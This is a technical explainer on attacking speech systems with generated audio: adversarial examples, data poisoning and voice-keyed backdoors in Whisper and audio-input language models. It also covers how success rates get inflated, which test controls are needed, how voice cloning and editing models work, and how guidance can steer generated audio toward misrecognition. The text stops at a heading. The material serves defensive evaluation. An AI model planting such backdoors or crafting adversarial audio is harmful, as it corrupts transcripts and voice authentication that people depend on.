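# Generated audio as an adversarial input and as poisoned training data: how the attacks work and how to test for them

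## What is attacked, by which route, and how success is counted

Generative audio models can read a text aloud in a chosen voice or make a recording sound like a different speaker while keeping the words. Newer ones can also rewrite a few seconds in the middle of a clip. Such audio can deceive people, and it can also be used to attack the many software systems that now take speech as input. An attacker can do this in two ways. The first is to send generated audio to an already trained system so that it makes an error. Researchers call a recording made for this purpose an adversarial example. The model gives a wrong answer to it, but a person hears nothing wrong. The second is data poisoning, in which the attacker places altered or mislabelled recordings in a model's training data. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when a trigger is present.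 The trigger may be a sound, a particular voice or a manner of speaking.

Published claims about these attacks tend to rest on a single percentage, the attack success rate. The rate is easy to inflate, often unintentionally, and its meaning depends on the system under attack and what the attacker could access.

### The systems

A speech recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper, turns speech into text. Its output can be any string of words, so an attacker can aim for anything from a whole false sentence to one missing "not".

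Speaker identification decides which of several known people is speaking, and speaker verification decides whether a voice belongs to the person claimed. Both turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. The system stores an embedding for each user at enrolment and compares new recordings with the stored embeddings. A verifier accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The simplest identifiers have no threshold and always return one of the known names, even for a stranger (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*).

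Command and emotion classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "stop" and "left", or "angry" and "sad". These lists are often short, which affects how success is counted, as discussed below. A deepfake detector is also a classifier, one that estimates whether a recording came from a generator. It is often used to protect a speaker verifier, in which case the attacker needs one recording that passes both. Kamel and colleagues write this as minimising $L_{auth} + \lambda L_{spoof}$. The first term falls as the verifier comes closer to accepting the voice, the second falls as the detector comes closer to classifying it as genuine, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the detector.

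Language models receive speech in one of two ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and the language model receives only the text. In the direct design, the model takes in the audio itself. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of the direct design: an encoder that turns audio into a numerical representation, a connector that reshapes this for the language model, and the language model, which produces the answer. This design keeps information about who is speaking and how, which a transcript drops. Attacks that depend on the speaker can still work against a cascade, because the recogniser hears the voice. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper's encoder retains enough about the speaker for a tampered Whisper to write false transcripts for one person only. The language model then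 receives text that contains no sign of the tampering.

### The two routes

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by when they happen. Adversarial examples are used at deployment, when the model no longer changes and the attacker needs a way to get audio to it. The attacker may upload a file, speak over a phone line, or play a sound near a microphone. A sound played near a microphone must still work after the loudspeaker and the room have distorted it.

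In the textbook attack, the attacker starts from a recording $x$ and adds a small disturbance $\delta$. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to choose $\delta$. Let $J(f(x+\delta), y)$ be the loss, a number that is small when the model's output for the disturbed recording matches the label $y$. A targeted attack makes the loss small for a label the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack makes it large for the true label and counts any wrong answer as a success. A limit on the size of $\delta$ keeps the change hard to hear. With generated audio the goal is the same, but the attacker adjusts the generator's settings instead of $\delta$.

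How well the search goes depends on what the attacker can find out. A white-box attacker has access to the inside of the model and can calculate which change to the audio will move the output in the desired direction. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either send queries and learn from the replies, or practise on a similar model and hope that the attack works on the target too. Sources define "black-box" differently. NIST includes attackers who receive the model's confidence scores, while Kamel and colleagues call that case grey-box and keep "black-box" for attackers who get only an accept or reject. Scores are much more informative than accept-or-reject decisions, so a claim that an attack "works black-box" should include what the replies contained and how many queries the attacker needed.

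Poisoning happens earlier. Kamel and colleagues formulate it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{D_p} A(\theta^*, D_{val}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in D_c \cup D_p} L(f_\theta(x), y), \quad |D_p| \le \epsilon |D_c|$$

The attacker chooses the poisoned set $D_p$. The developer, unaware of the poisoning, trains as usual on the clean data $D_c$ and $D_p$ together, which produces parameters $\theta^*$. The function $A$ measures how far the resulting model does what the attacker wanted, and $\epsilon$ caps the amount of poisoned data. In this formulation, the attacker controls only the poisoned data and has to guess how training on it will affect the model.

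An attacker who can mislabel training clips, for example by labelling a happy clip "angry", has an easier task than one who alters only the sound. However, anyone who listens to a mislabelled clip and checks its label can spot the mismatch. A clip with altered sound and a correct label passes that inspection.

According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at use. The attacker has to put the trigger in the poisoned examples and again in the input that activates the backdoor. The attack by Krčo and colleagues is a recent exception. Its trigger is a person's natural voice, so the backdoor activates whenever that person speaks, even if the attacker is elsewhere. However, the attacker must first fine-tune the model's weights, which requires much deeper access than adding files to a dataset.

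| Attack | The attacker must know | must control | must supply at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input, white-box | The model's structure and parameters | The audio that reaches the system | The adversarial recording |
| Adversarial input, black-box | Replies to queries, or a similar model to practise on | The audio that reaches the system | The adversarial recording |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Where the developer gets training data | Some training examples, often with their labels | Nothing |
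| Backdoor with a trigger the attacker applies | Where the developer gets training data | Some training examples, often with their labels | Audio that carries the trigger |
| Backdoor keyed to one person's voice | Who the target is, and how they sound | Fine-tuning of the model | Nothing |

The table omits attacks through components trained by somebody else, which developers routinely build on and which may already be poisoned. Fortier and colleagues froze a poisoned encoder inside a system and trained everything else on clean data. The trigger still produced the attacker's label in 63.5% of cases for emotion recognition, but it never produced the attacker's sentence for transcription. Later training on clean data may well help, but it does not guarantee protection.

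### The counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that output in advance. Untargeted attacks need more careful counting, because models also make mistakes without being attacked. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which studies soundtrack attacks on models that take in video, sound and text, counts only the questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the attack makes it get 30 of those 70 wrong, the attack success rate is 30/70, or 43%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack would give 60%, but the model was already making half of those errors before the attack.

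The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, but papers differ in the denominator they use. The cap in the formula above is relative to the clean data, so $\epsilon = 10\%$ there means 9.1% of the whole training set. *SPBA* (2025), on backdoors in speech classifiers, instead gives the number of poisoned samples, which must be divided by the dataset size before it can be compared with rates in other papers. Repeated samples also complicate comparison. Krčo and colleagues used 20 minutes of the target's speech but repeated it twelve times in the training mix, so the model was trained on the equivalent of four hours.

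A claim that an attack works at low poisoning rates is worth checking against the rates tested. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) tested rates from 10% to 100% in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, and used 60% to compare datasets, yet they describe their attack as effective at low rates. Few attackers will control 60% of a training set. Fortier and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 7.5%.

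Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. A backdoor that greatly reduces it will soon be noticed, so it should be reported alongside the accuracy of the same model trained on clean data. Huang and colleagues report an average drop from 86.99% to 84.63% at poisoning rates up to 60%. The attack success rate should never be reported without clean accuracy, as one of their extreme settings shows. At a poisoning rate of 100%, on an English dataset with ten emotions, all four of their models reached attack success rates above 90%, while clean accuracy fell to between 22% and 29%. Every training clip in that setting was labelled "angry", so a model that answered "angry" to every input would have had a perfect attack success rate without any backdoor.

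The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger for which the model still gives the attacker's output (many papers call it the false-positive rate). It depends heavily on which ordinary inputs the tester tries. When Krčo and colleagues planted their backdoor in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that takes audio directly, it activated on 3.8% of clips by other speakers from the collection that had supplied the target's voice. It activated on 26% of clips from FLEURS, a separate set of test recordings, so testing only on the first collection would have made the attack look fairly selective.

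For speech recognisers, word error rate takes the place of accuracy. Count the words that the transcript substitutes ($S$), deletes ($D$) and inserts ($I$), and divide by the number of words actually spoken ($N$):

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Word error rate can exceed 100% if the transcript contains enough extra words. It also captures damage that a count of false activations misses. The backdoored Whisper-medium in the same study never produced the attacker's phrase on FLEURS, but its word error rate there rose from 6.69% to 13.24%. Word error rate doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. If someone says "do not open the door" and the transcript reads "do open the door", the word error rate is 20%, the same as for a misspelt name in a sentence of that length.

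### A count that flatters the attacker

A tester might evaluate an attack on a three-emotion classifier using 300 clips, 100 of each emotion, with "angry" as the attacker's target. The tester adds the trigger to all 300 clips and counts how many the classifier labels "angry". If the classifier is perfect and the trigger has no effect, the 100 angry clips are still labelled "angry", so the reported attack success rate is 100/300, or 33%. With ten equally represented classes, the rate would be 10%.

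The remedy is to leave out the clips that already belong to the target class. The dead trigger then scores 0 out of 200. If a working trigger turns 100 of those 200 clips into "angry", the corrected rate is 50%, where the naive count gives 200/300, or 67%. For $K$ balanced classes, a naive rate $r$ converts to a corrected rate $s$ by

$$s = \frac{r - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

provided that the clips already in the target class all counted as hits.

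A clean model also makes mistakes, so its error rate on the same triggered clips usually has to be subtracted from the backdoored model's rate. If the clean model mistakes 12 of the 200 clips for "angry" (6%) and the backdoored model reaches 56%, the poisoning has added 50 percentage points.

The formula that Huang and colleagues give for the attack success rate averages over every triggered test clip, including clips that already belong to the target class. Their weakest result is 37.5%, on a Mandarin dataset with six emotions. If that test set was balanced, the corrected figure is 25%, whereas a rate of 100% would stay at 100%. The uncorrected count therefore inflates the results of weak attacks most, and those are the attacks where a reader most needs to know whether there was any effect. (Their averages also need checking, because the text gives a mean of 53.1% for the Mandarin dataset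 but the four results in their table average 47.2%.) *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), another study of speech classifiers, avoids the problem by measuring success on test clips drawn from the classes under attack.

Two attempts by Fortier and colleagues to pass on an emotion backdoor through a reused part scored 19.1% and 17.2%, and they class both as failures. With six emotions, a trigger that had no effect would score 16.7% if angry clips stayed in the count. If angry clips were excluded, the scores could simply reflect the errors of a classifier whose clean accuracy was around 61%. "Failed" looks like the right word in either case, although 19% might sound like a modest success to someone who did not know the baseline.

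*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for backdoor research in general, also uses robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that still receive their original label. Together with the attack success rate, this distinguishes a trigger that steers a model towards the target label from one that only causes errors. In an example from a French dataset with seven emotions, Huang and colleagues report that a backdoored model gave triggered clips their true label only about 2% of the time, averaged over the classes. Even if all the correctly labelled clips were angry ones, at most about 14% (7 × 2%) of the angry clips were labelled "angry". Their set-up states that the backdoor targeted "angry", so nearly all of those clips should have kept that label. The trigger clearly disrupted classification in this example, but whether it steered the model towards the target is much less clear.

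Repeated tries can also inflate a success rate, and generators make repetition easy because each run yields a slightly different clip. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work this out for attempts to make chatbots break their rules in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so an attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They found a published comparison that set the best of 392 tries for one method against a single try for its rival. Reporting the best of many tries is fine as long as the baseline gets equally many.

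An unreliable judge can make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from the same paper, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge who is right 80% of the time scores both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Such errors hardly matter when success means a fixed label or an exact phrase, but they matter more when a listener or another model has to decide whether an answer counts as wrong.

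### Controls

A sound test of an attack with generated audio needs at least these comparisons:

- The same trigger on a clean model. Krčo and colleagues tried to make Whisper reverse the meaning of one speaker's sentences by adding or removing a "not". Their backdoored model did so in 35.0% of suitable clips and an unpoisoned one in 3.4%, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoning.
- Ordinary generated speech with no adversarial aim. A model may stumble over synthetic speech simply because it is synthetic, and a backdoor may respond to traces of the generator instead of the intended voice. The worry is a reasonable one: inside the backdoored Whisper, real and cloned speech of the same person formed separate clusters.
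- Random noise of equal strength. Hussain and colleagues found that Whisper reacted mainly to how large a disturbance was, with attack success above 97% under severe distortion. At that level a clever attack and plain hiss may be hard to tell apart. Where a generated clip replaces the recording altogether, a random change to the generator's settings, of similar size, would probably serve the same purpose.
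- Several random seeds, meaning repeated training runs that differ only in chance choices such as the order of the examples. Over three seeds, the Whisper backdoor averaged 53.2% on audio with telephone bandwidth, with a standard deviation of 49 points. Three percentages can only spread that widely if one is close to 100 and another close to 0. The average describes none of the runs well.

### When nothing lies on top

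Many older attacks add a sound to a recording, such as a click, a burst of noise or an ultrasonic tone, and a defender can look for that sound. Krčo and colleagues cite an earlier backdoor in Whisper that used environmental sounds as triggers. Because the triggers were not speech, a voice activity detector, which picks out the stretches that contain speech, was enough to weaken the attack.

Generated audio can carry a trigger that can't be separated from the speech. When a voice converter regenerates a whole utterance, the trigger is part of the new voice rather than a sound added to a recording. *Fake the Real* (2023) used voice conversion as the trigger and reports attack success rates above 99% on four speech classifiers. Those rates are comparable to those of BadNets, an older method that adds a fixed pattern to the input, and the converted clips scored better for speech quality. A filter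 that looks for an added pattern may find nothing, although the generator can leave other traces.

"Generated" does not always mean this, however. Huang and colleagues use synthetic speech as the trigger, but they add it to an existing waveform as a short snippet near the end, where a filter could in principle find it. Krčo and colleagues use generated audio only in training, where cloned speech makes up 18 of the 20 minutes of target audio. Once the system is in use, a real person talking normally triggers the backdoor.

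## How generative models make and edit speech and sound

Whether a defender can find a trigger in a recording depends partly on how much of the recording a generator produced. Text-to-speech and voice conversion both generate every sample, but voice conversion follows the words and timing of an existing recording. An editing tool may regenerate half a second and copy the rest. Most of these tools rely on a few kinds of model, and an attacker can use the same mathematics that lets users specify a voice to steer the output toward audio that causes an error.

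### From waveform to a smaller representation and back

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. At 44.1 kHz, the sampling rate of a CD, ten seconds of single-channel speech is 441,000 numbers. A few generators, including *BareWave* (2026), produce these numbers directly. Most generate a smaller representation of the audio, then expand it into a waveform.

The smaller representation is often a mel-spectrogram, which shows sound energy over time and frequency, with frequencies spaced roughly as the ear hears them. It omits phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, so many waveforms fit the same spectrogram. A vocoder is a model that produces one plausible waveform from the spectrogram. Different vocoders fill in the missing detail differently, and each may leave its own traces in the sound.

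Other systems learn their own compression. An encoder shrinks the audio into a compact representation, called the latent space, and a decoder restores the audio from it. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish text-to-speech system whose encoder reduces each second of 16 kHz audio from 16,000 numbers to 1,600, arranged as 25 frames of 64.

A neural codec also rounds each frame to entries in fixed lists called codebooks, which turns the recording into a string of whole numbers, known as codes or tokens. The voice-cloning model in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 frames a second with ten codes each. Each code has 4,096 possible values, or 12 bits, so a second of speech takes 15 × 10 × 12 = 1,800 bits. The first code in a frame mainly carries what the person is saying, and each of the other nine corrects the error left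 by the codes before it.

Encoding and decoding a recording degrades it even if nobody edits it. When Clark and colleagues did this to real clips, the results scored 88.7 out of 100 for speaker similarity to the originals. Saygili and colleagues measured 0.93 out of 1 for the encoder they adopted and 0.71 for an older codec. (The two teams used different models to compare voices, so their scores are not comparable.) A test of generated audio therefore needs the original recording, passed through the same encoder and decoder without an edit, as a further control. Otherwise the tester may attribute errors to an attack when the compression caused them.

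### Diffusion, one step at a time

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from audio, and then generates new audio by starting from noise alone. Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models Through Anti-Memorization Guidance*, give the standard equations. Let $x_0$ be a clean mel-spectrogram or latent code and $\varepsilon$ random noise of the same size, with mean 0 and variance 1. Training mixes the two:

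$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at the first step and falls towards 0, where only noise remains.

Suppose one cell of a mel-spectrogram has the value 0.8 after scaling, $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, and the noise drawn for the cell is −0.5. The weights on the value and the noise are then 0.8 and 0.6, and the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34.

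The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction, $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. It can use the neighbouring cells to tell speech from noise, because real speech has regular patterns that noise lacks.

Generation runs the process in reverse. Suppose the network predicts −0.4 for the cell above, which is slightly wrong. Rearranging the noising equation gives an estimate of the clean value:

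$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} = \frac{0.34 + 0.24}{0.8} = 0.725$$

The sampler then mixes the predicted noise back into that estimate at the next, lower noise level. If $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.81$, the new value is 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.436 × (−0.4), or about 0.48. The network makes another prediction from this slightly less noisy value, which can correct the earlier error. Messina and colleagues used 100 such steps with Stable Audio Open, an open model that generates sound from a text description.

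Many papers speak of the score instead of the noise. The score, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$, is the direction in which a noisy input becomes more probable, and a noise predictor supplies it up to a scale factor:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

In the example, the score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. It is positive, so the cell's value should rise. Guidance changes this score.

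### Flow matching and codec language models

Flow matching also turns noise into audio, but it trains on straight paths between the two. Its notation is usually reversed, with $x_0$ for the noise and $x_1$ for the audio. The point at time $t$ is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. With the same noise of −0.5 and the same clean value of 0.8, the halfway point is 0.15 and the velocity is 1.3. Moving from 0.15 at that velocity for the remaining half unit of time gives exactly 0.8.

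The sampler takes several short steps rather than one because many recordings are compatible with the same half-noisy input, and the network can only predict their average direction. *dots.tts.edit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps to edit speech. *X-Voice* (2026), which clones voices across 30 languages, applies flow matching to mel-spectrograms.

A codec language model generates speech much as a chatbot generates text. It computes a probability for every possible next code, samples one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In one version of the system in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the main network generates the first code of each frame, a smaller module adds the other fifteen, and a lightweight decoder turns them into sound. Such models can skip words, stop early or continue past the end of the text. These failures were common enough that Clark and colleagues devoted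 a separate training stage to them. Evaluators should therefore check a clip's length as well as its transcript.

Many current systems combine the two approaches. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes the widely used CosyVoice 3.0, in which a language model writes speech tokens, flow matching turns them into a mel-spectrogram, and a vocoder makes the waveform. Alania-2 and dots.tts.edit generate one short patch after another, as a language model does, but use diffusion or flow matching to fill each patch with continuous values. In *Multi Codec Discrete Diffusion Model for Text Guided Speech Inpainting and Editing*, Shoham, Dror and Gal (2026) apply a form of diffusion to codes rather than continuous values, hiding some of the codes and filling them in over several rounds.

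A small change to a continuous latent changes the audio slightly, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate which changes help. That calculation is harder when the model draws codes from a list, because one code can't be changed gradually into another. Attacks on codec language models are therefore more likely to search over many outputs or fine-tune the generator.

### Choosing the words and the voice

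In text conditioning, the network receives the transcript as an extra input and learns during training which sounds go with it. Another input specifies the voice, and two kinds are common.

A speech model can be given a particular voice through a speaker embedding, as used in speaker verification, or through a reference clip. With a clip, the model receives the recording itself, often with its transcript, and continues in the same manner. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes both methods and reports that the clip better preserves prosody (the rhythm, melody and emphasis of speech). *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) uses both at once to give a video generator a chosen voice.

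Clark and colleagues compared the two inputs, an embedding and a clip, in one model over 55 test sets. Word error rates were almost equal, at 6.71% with the embedding and 6.70% with the clip, but speaker similarity was higher with the embedding, at 81.2 against 69.8. The speaker model that produced these similarity scores had also supplied a small part of the reward during training, which may have inflated both somewhat. On the clean recordings, clones from an embedding scored 83.4, while real recordings of the same people scored 70.7. A clone can't sound more like a person than the person does, so the score must also depend on something other than identity, perhaps the sound of a particular recording session.

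A reference clip can pass on its pace and pitch as well as the speaker's voice. In *RSE-TTS*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) compress a reference clip into eight vectors. They held a separate speaker embedding fixed and swapped in clips of the same person reading fast, slowly or at a high pitch. The speech generated for new sentences was 7.0% shorter with fast clips and 13.4% longer with slow ones, and high-pitched clips raised its pitch by six semitones. This confounds tests of a backdoor that is supposed to respond to a voice. Clones made from a single clip share its pace and pitch as well as its speaker, so the backdoor may have learned to respond to the pace or pitch instead.

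How a model uses the reference clip also affects whether it skips words. Alania-2 first treated new text as a continuation of the clip, and users complained of missing words. Saygili and colleagues then used the clip only as a guide to the voice and added checks on each piece of output. Skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7%, while speaker similarity on clean references stayed the same.

### How much speech a clone needs

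*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* advertises cloning from three seconds of speech, and Saygili and colleagues accept clips of 3 to 30 seconds. In 2026, three seconds is enough to clone a voice, but more speech produces a better clone.

Ma and colleagues compared clones of 30 speakers with separate real recordings. Mean similarity rose from 0.378 with about 3 seconds of reference audio to 0.448 with 6, 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24. All conditions also used a speaker embedding from the 24-second clip, so an attacker with only 3 seconds of audio would probably do worse than 0.378. In Alania-2, similarity rose from 0.56 at 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds, although this test covered only four speakers.

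Listeners seem less sensitive to the length of the reference audio than these scores are. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated speaker similarity on a five-point scale at 3.87 with 2 seconds of reference audio, 4.02 with 6 seconds and 4.03 with 8. The margins of error are about 0.1, so even the difference between 2 and 8 seconds is modest.

Beyond 30 seconds, the effect of a longer reference recording depends on the model. With a 60-second reference, Alania-2's character error rate, which is like word error rate but counts letters, reached 47%. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) tests a model built for long references, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. The voice match stayed about the same throughout, while speech rate, emphasis and intonation generally improved up to about ten minutes. The extra audio seems to help such a model copy how a person talks more than how their voice sounds.

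An attacker with a few minutes of speech can also fine-tune a model on it. Saygili and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for each voice on one to five minutes of recordings, which raised mean similarity for four speakers from 0.651 to 0.770. This gain was larger than any they got from lengthening the reference clip.

Clean speech also matters. Background noise only 12 decibels quieter than the voice made Alania-2 skip between 29% and 49% of the words. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found that longer references helped some speakers and hurt others, and suggests that quality matters more than length. Its results don't establish this, because many of the clips were short recordings joined together or long ones cut up, and the joins may have caused the harm.

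A tester should assume that an attacker can clone a usable voice from three seconds of speech, and that 20 to 30 seconds of clean speech gives most of the similarity to the speaker that is possible without fine-tuning. A voicemail greeting or a short video supplies that much. The length of the recording doesn't limit how much speech the attacker can generate, and that amount is what matters for poisoning.

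### Guidance, and how it can point at an error

Conditioning has to be built in during training. Guidance can add a request later, while the model is generating. It starts from Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, where $x$ is the audio and $y$ a property the user wants. After taking logarithms and the gradient with respect to $x$, the term $p(y)$ disappears, because it doesn't depend on the audio:

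$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the score, which the diffusion model already supplies. The second comes from a separate classifier that estimates how likely the audio is to have the property. If $y$ is "sounds like speaker A", the classifier is a speaker identifier, and its gradient shows how to change the audio so that speaker A becomes more likely. In terms of predicted noise, with a strength $s$ chosen by the user, the sampler uses

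$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

In the earlier example the network predicted −0.4. If the classifier's gradient for that cell is 0.5 and $s$ is 1, the guided prediction is −0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.7, and the estimated clean value rises from 0.725 to 0.95.

The sampler uses only the classifier's gradient, so any differentiable function that scores audio can replace the classifier. Messina and colleagues used this for a harmless purpose, to stop Stable Audio Open from reproducing its training data. They measured how similar the audio was to its nearest training clip as it was being generated, and used the gradient of that similarity to steer the audio away from the clip. Used alone, this guidance cut mean similarity from 0.69 to 0.41.

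An attacker can put the model under attack in the same place. Let $f$ be a speech recogniser or speaker identifier, $y'$ the wrong output the attacker wants, and $L(f(x), y')$ the loss for that output. The sampler then aims, roughly, at audio drawn in proportion to

$$p(x)\,e^{-\lambda L(f(x),\,y')}$$

The factor $p(x)$ is large for audio that resembles the generator's training data, and the exponential is large for audio that $f$ gets wrong. $p(x)$ replaces the limit on $\delta$ in the textbook attack, and $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance to the training data the attacker will give up to cause an error. The terms also add, so an attacker can steer towards an error while keeping a condition such as "sounds like speaker A".

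This explains how a clip can be adversarial without an added sound, but the clip may not sound natural. In the experiment by Messina and colleagues, the similarity term lowered the match between audio and text prompt from 0.32 to 0.20. An adversarial term probably degrades the output in similar ways, and an attack paper should report that degradation at the strength used to achieve its success rate. The attacker also needs the gradient of $f$ or of a similar model.

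*DiffAttack* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) varies the idea by building the adversarial term into the training of a voice converter. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) instead searches a speech generator's latent space, using only the transcripts the recognizer returns.

Most speech generators use guidance without a separate classifier. Bayes' rule, rearranged, makes the classifier's gradient equal to the difference between two scores, one with the condition and one without. A model that has trained both ways can supply both:

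$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\,\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

Papers define guidance strength in two ways. Ordinary conditioning is $s = 1$ in this formula but $w = 0$ in the version that *X-Voice* uses, so $s = 1 + w$. Stronger guidance improves some properties and worsens others. *X-Voice* reports a closer match to the text but less natural speech and a weaker voice match. When Saygili and colleagues used stronger guidance to design voices from written descriptions, predicted naturalness improved, but the number of voices with the requested gender fell from 30 to 27 out of 32.

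### Regenerating an existing recording

The simplest way to edit a recording is partial noising, which adds noise up to an intermediate step and then runs the reverse process with a new description. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$ the original still has a weight of 0.8, while at 0.04 its weight is 0.2 and little more than the broad outline remains. The whole clip passes through the model, so every part changes at least slightly. Defenders use the same operation, called purification, to remove hostile alterations.

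Inversion is meant to keep more of the original recording. A flow-matching model moves from noise to audio along a path that depends only on the starting point and the conditions. In principle, a tool can therefore follow the path backwards to find the noise that would have produced a given recording, then run forwards again with one condition changed. In practice, the backward steps don't exactly undo the forward ones. As a toy example, let the velocity at every point equal the current value. A forward step of length 0.1 takes 1.0 to 1.1. The backward step uses the velocity at 1.1 instead of the velocity at 1.0, so it arrives at 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99. Ten steps forward and ten back return about 0.90. *FlowSonic* (Boudaghi and Zare, 2026), a music editing method, uses more accurate integration to limit this accumulated error.

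*DirectAudioEdit* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a clip each editing method keeps. In one task, replacing a sound event, it compared mel-spectrograms before and after the edit on a scale where 1 means identical. With the sound generator AudioLDM2, partial noising scored 0.309, plain inversion scored 0.501, and inversion that records a whole noisy path instead of one starting point scored 0.681. But plain inversion matched the requested sound less well than partial noising did, at 34.8 against 43.4. A high preservation score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of whether the edit happened.

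The paper's own method skips inversion. At each step, it adds the same noise to the original and to the current version of the edit. The model then predicts one denoising step for the original under the old description and one for the edit under the new description, and the method applies the difference between the two predictions. It scored 0.695 for preservation and 41.6 for the match to the requested sound, close to the best inversion method on both, and was up to 64.5% faster.

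Speech adds a difficulty because a new word seldom lasts exactly as long as the one it replaces. *AST* (2026) aligns the two transcripts, keeps the inverted noise for words that appear in both, inserts fresh noise for the new words and runs the model forward over the joined sequence. This produced artefacts at the joins and shifted the rhythm and melody nearby. A correction that pulls the unchanged words back towards the original mel-spectrogram reduced word error rate on clean recordings from 5.6% to 3.6%. *AST* also reports the best preservation of timing, but on those recordings its lead over the next system, 0.2162 to 0.2189, is smaller than one standard deviation of either figure. Its lead is clearer on harder recordings.

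### Changing one word

In gap filling, the model generates a hidden stretch of audio from the new transcript and the sound on both sides. In *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026), a language model generates the missing codes from those before and after the gap, and a flow-matching decoder produces the voice and acoustics. *EditVoice* (2026) regenerates only the edited region and copies the original mel-spectrogram frames for the rest.

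A tool can copy the frames outside the gap and still change the waveform there if it sends the whole clip through a vocoder again, which can alter samples far from the edit. A tester who has the original can line up the two recordings and subtract one from the other outside the gap. If the result is exactly zero, the tool pasted the original samples back, and any difference in background noise will appear at the edges of the gap.

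A suitable baseline shows how much of the error rate comes from the edit. Clark and colleagues measured a word error rate of 13.60% on edited sentences and 10.17% on the same recordings after encoding and decoding alone. The edit added 3.4 percentage points, and the rest came from the codec, the recogniser and the difficulty of the recordings.

Some editors regenerate the complete utterance and learn to reproduce the parts that should stay. *dots.tts.edit* compares several editors on long or multiple word changes and includes an untouched copy of the source as a reference:

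| Output | Error rate in edited words | Error rate elsewhere | Timing drift | Pitch drift (semitones) | Speaker similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy | 178.5% | 0.17% | 7.75% | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| FireRedTTS3-Instruct | 152.2% | 1.19% | 12.55% | 2.01 | 0.862 |
| AuK | 103.7% | 1.53% | 11.60% | 1.94 | 0.870 |
| Step-Audio-EditX | 19.5% | 0.85% | 11.56% | 2.94 | 0.732 |
| dots.tts.edit | 14.5% | 0.85% | 7.57% | 1.86 | 0.771 |

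The two editors with the highest speaker similarity largely failed to make the requested change, so part of their advantage may come from leaving more of the source unaltered. The timing measure is noisy enough that even the untouched copy scores 7.75%, so the 7.57% for dots.tts.edit can't be distinguished from perfect preservation. The pitch drift for dots.tts.edit is probably real, since it is 1.86 semitones, well above the copy's 0.80.

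### Changing the speaker

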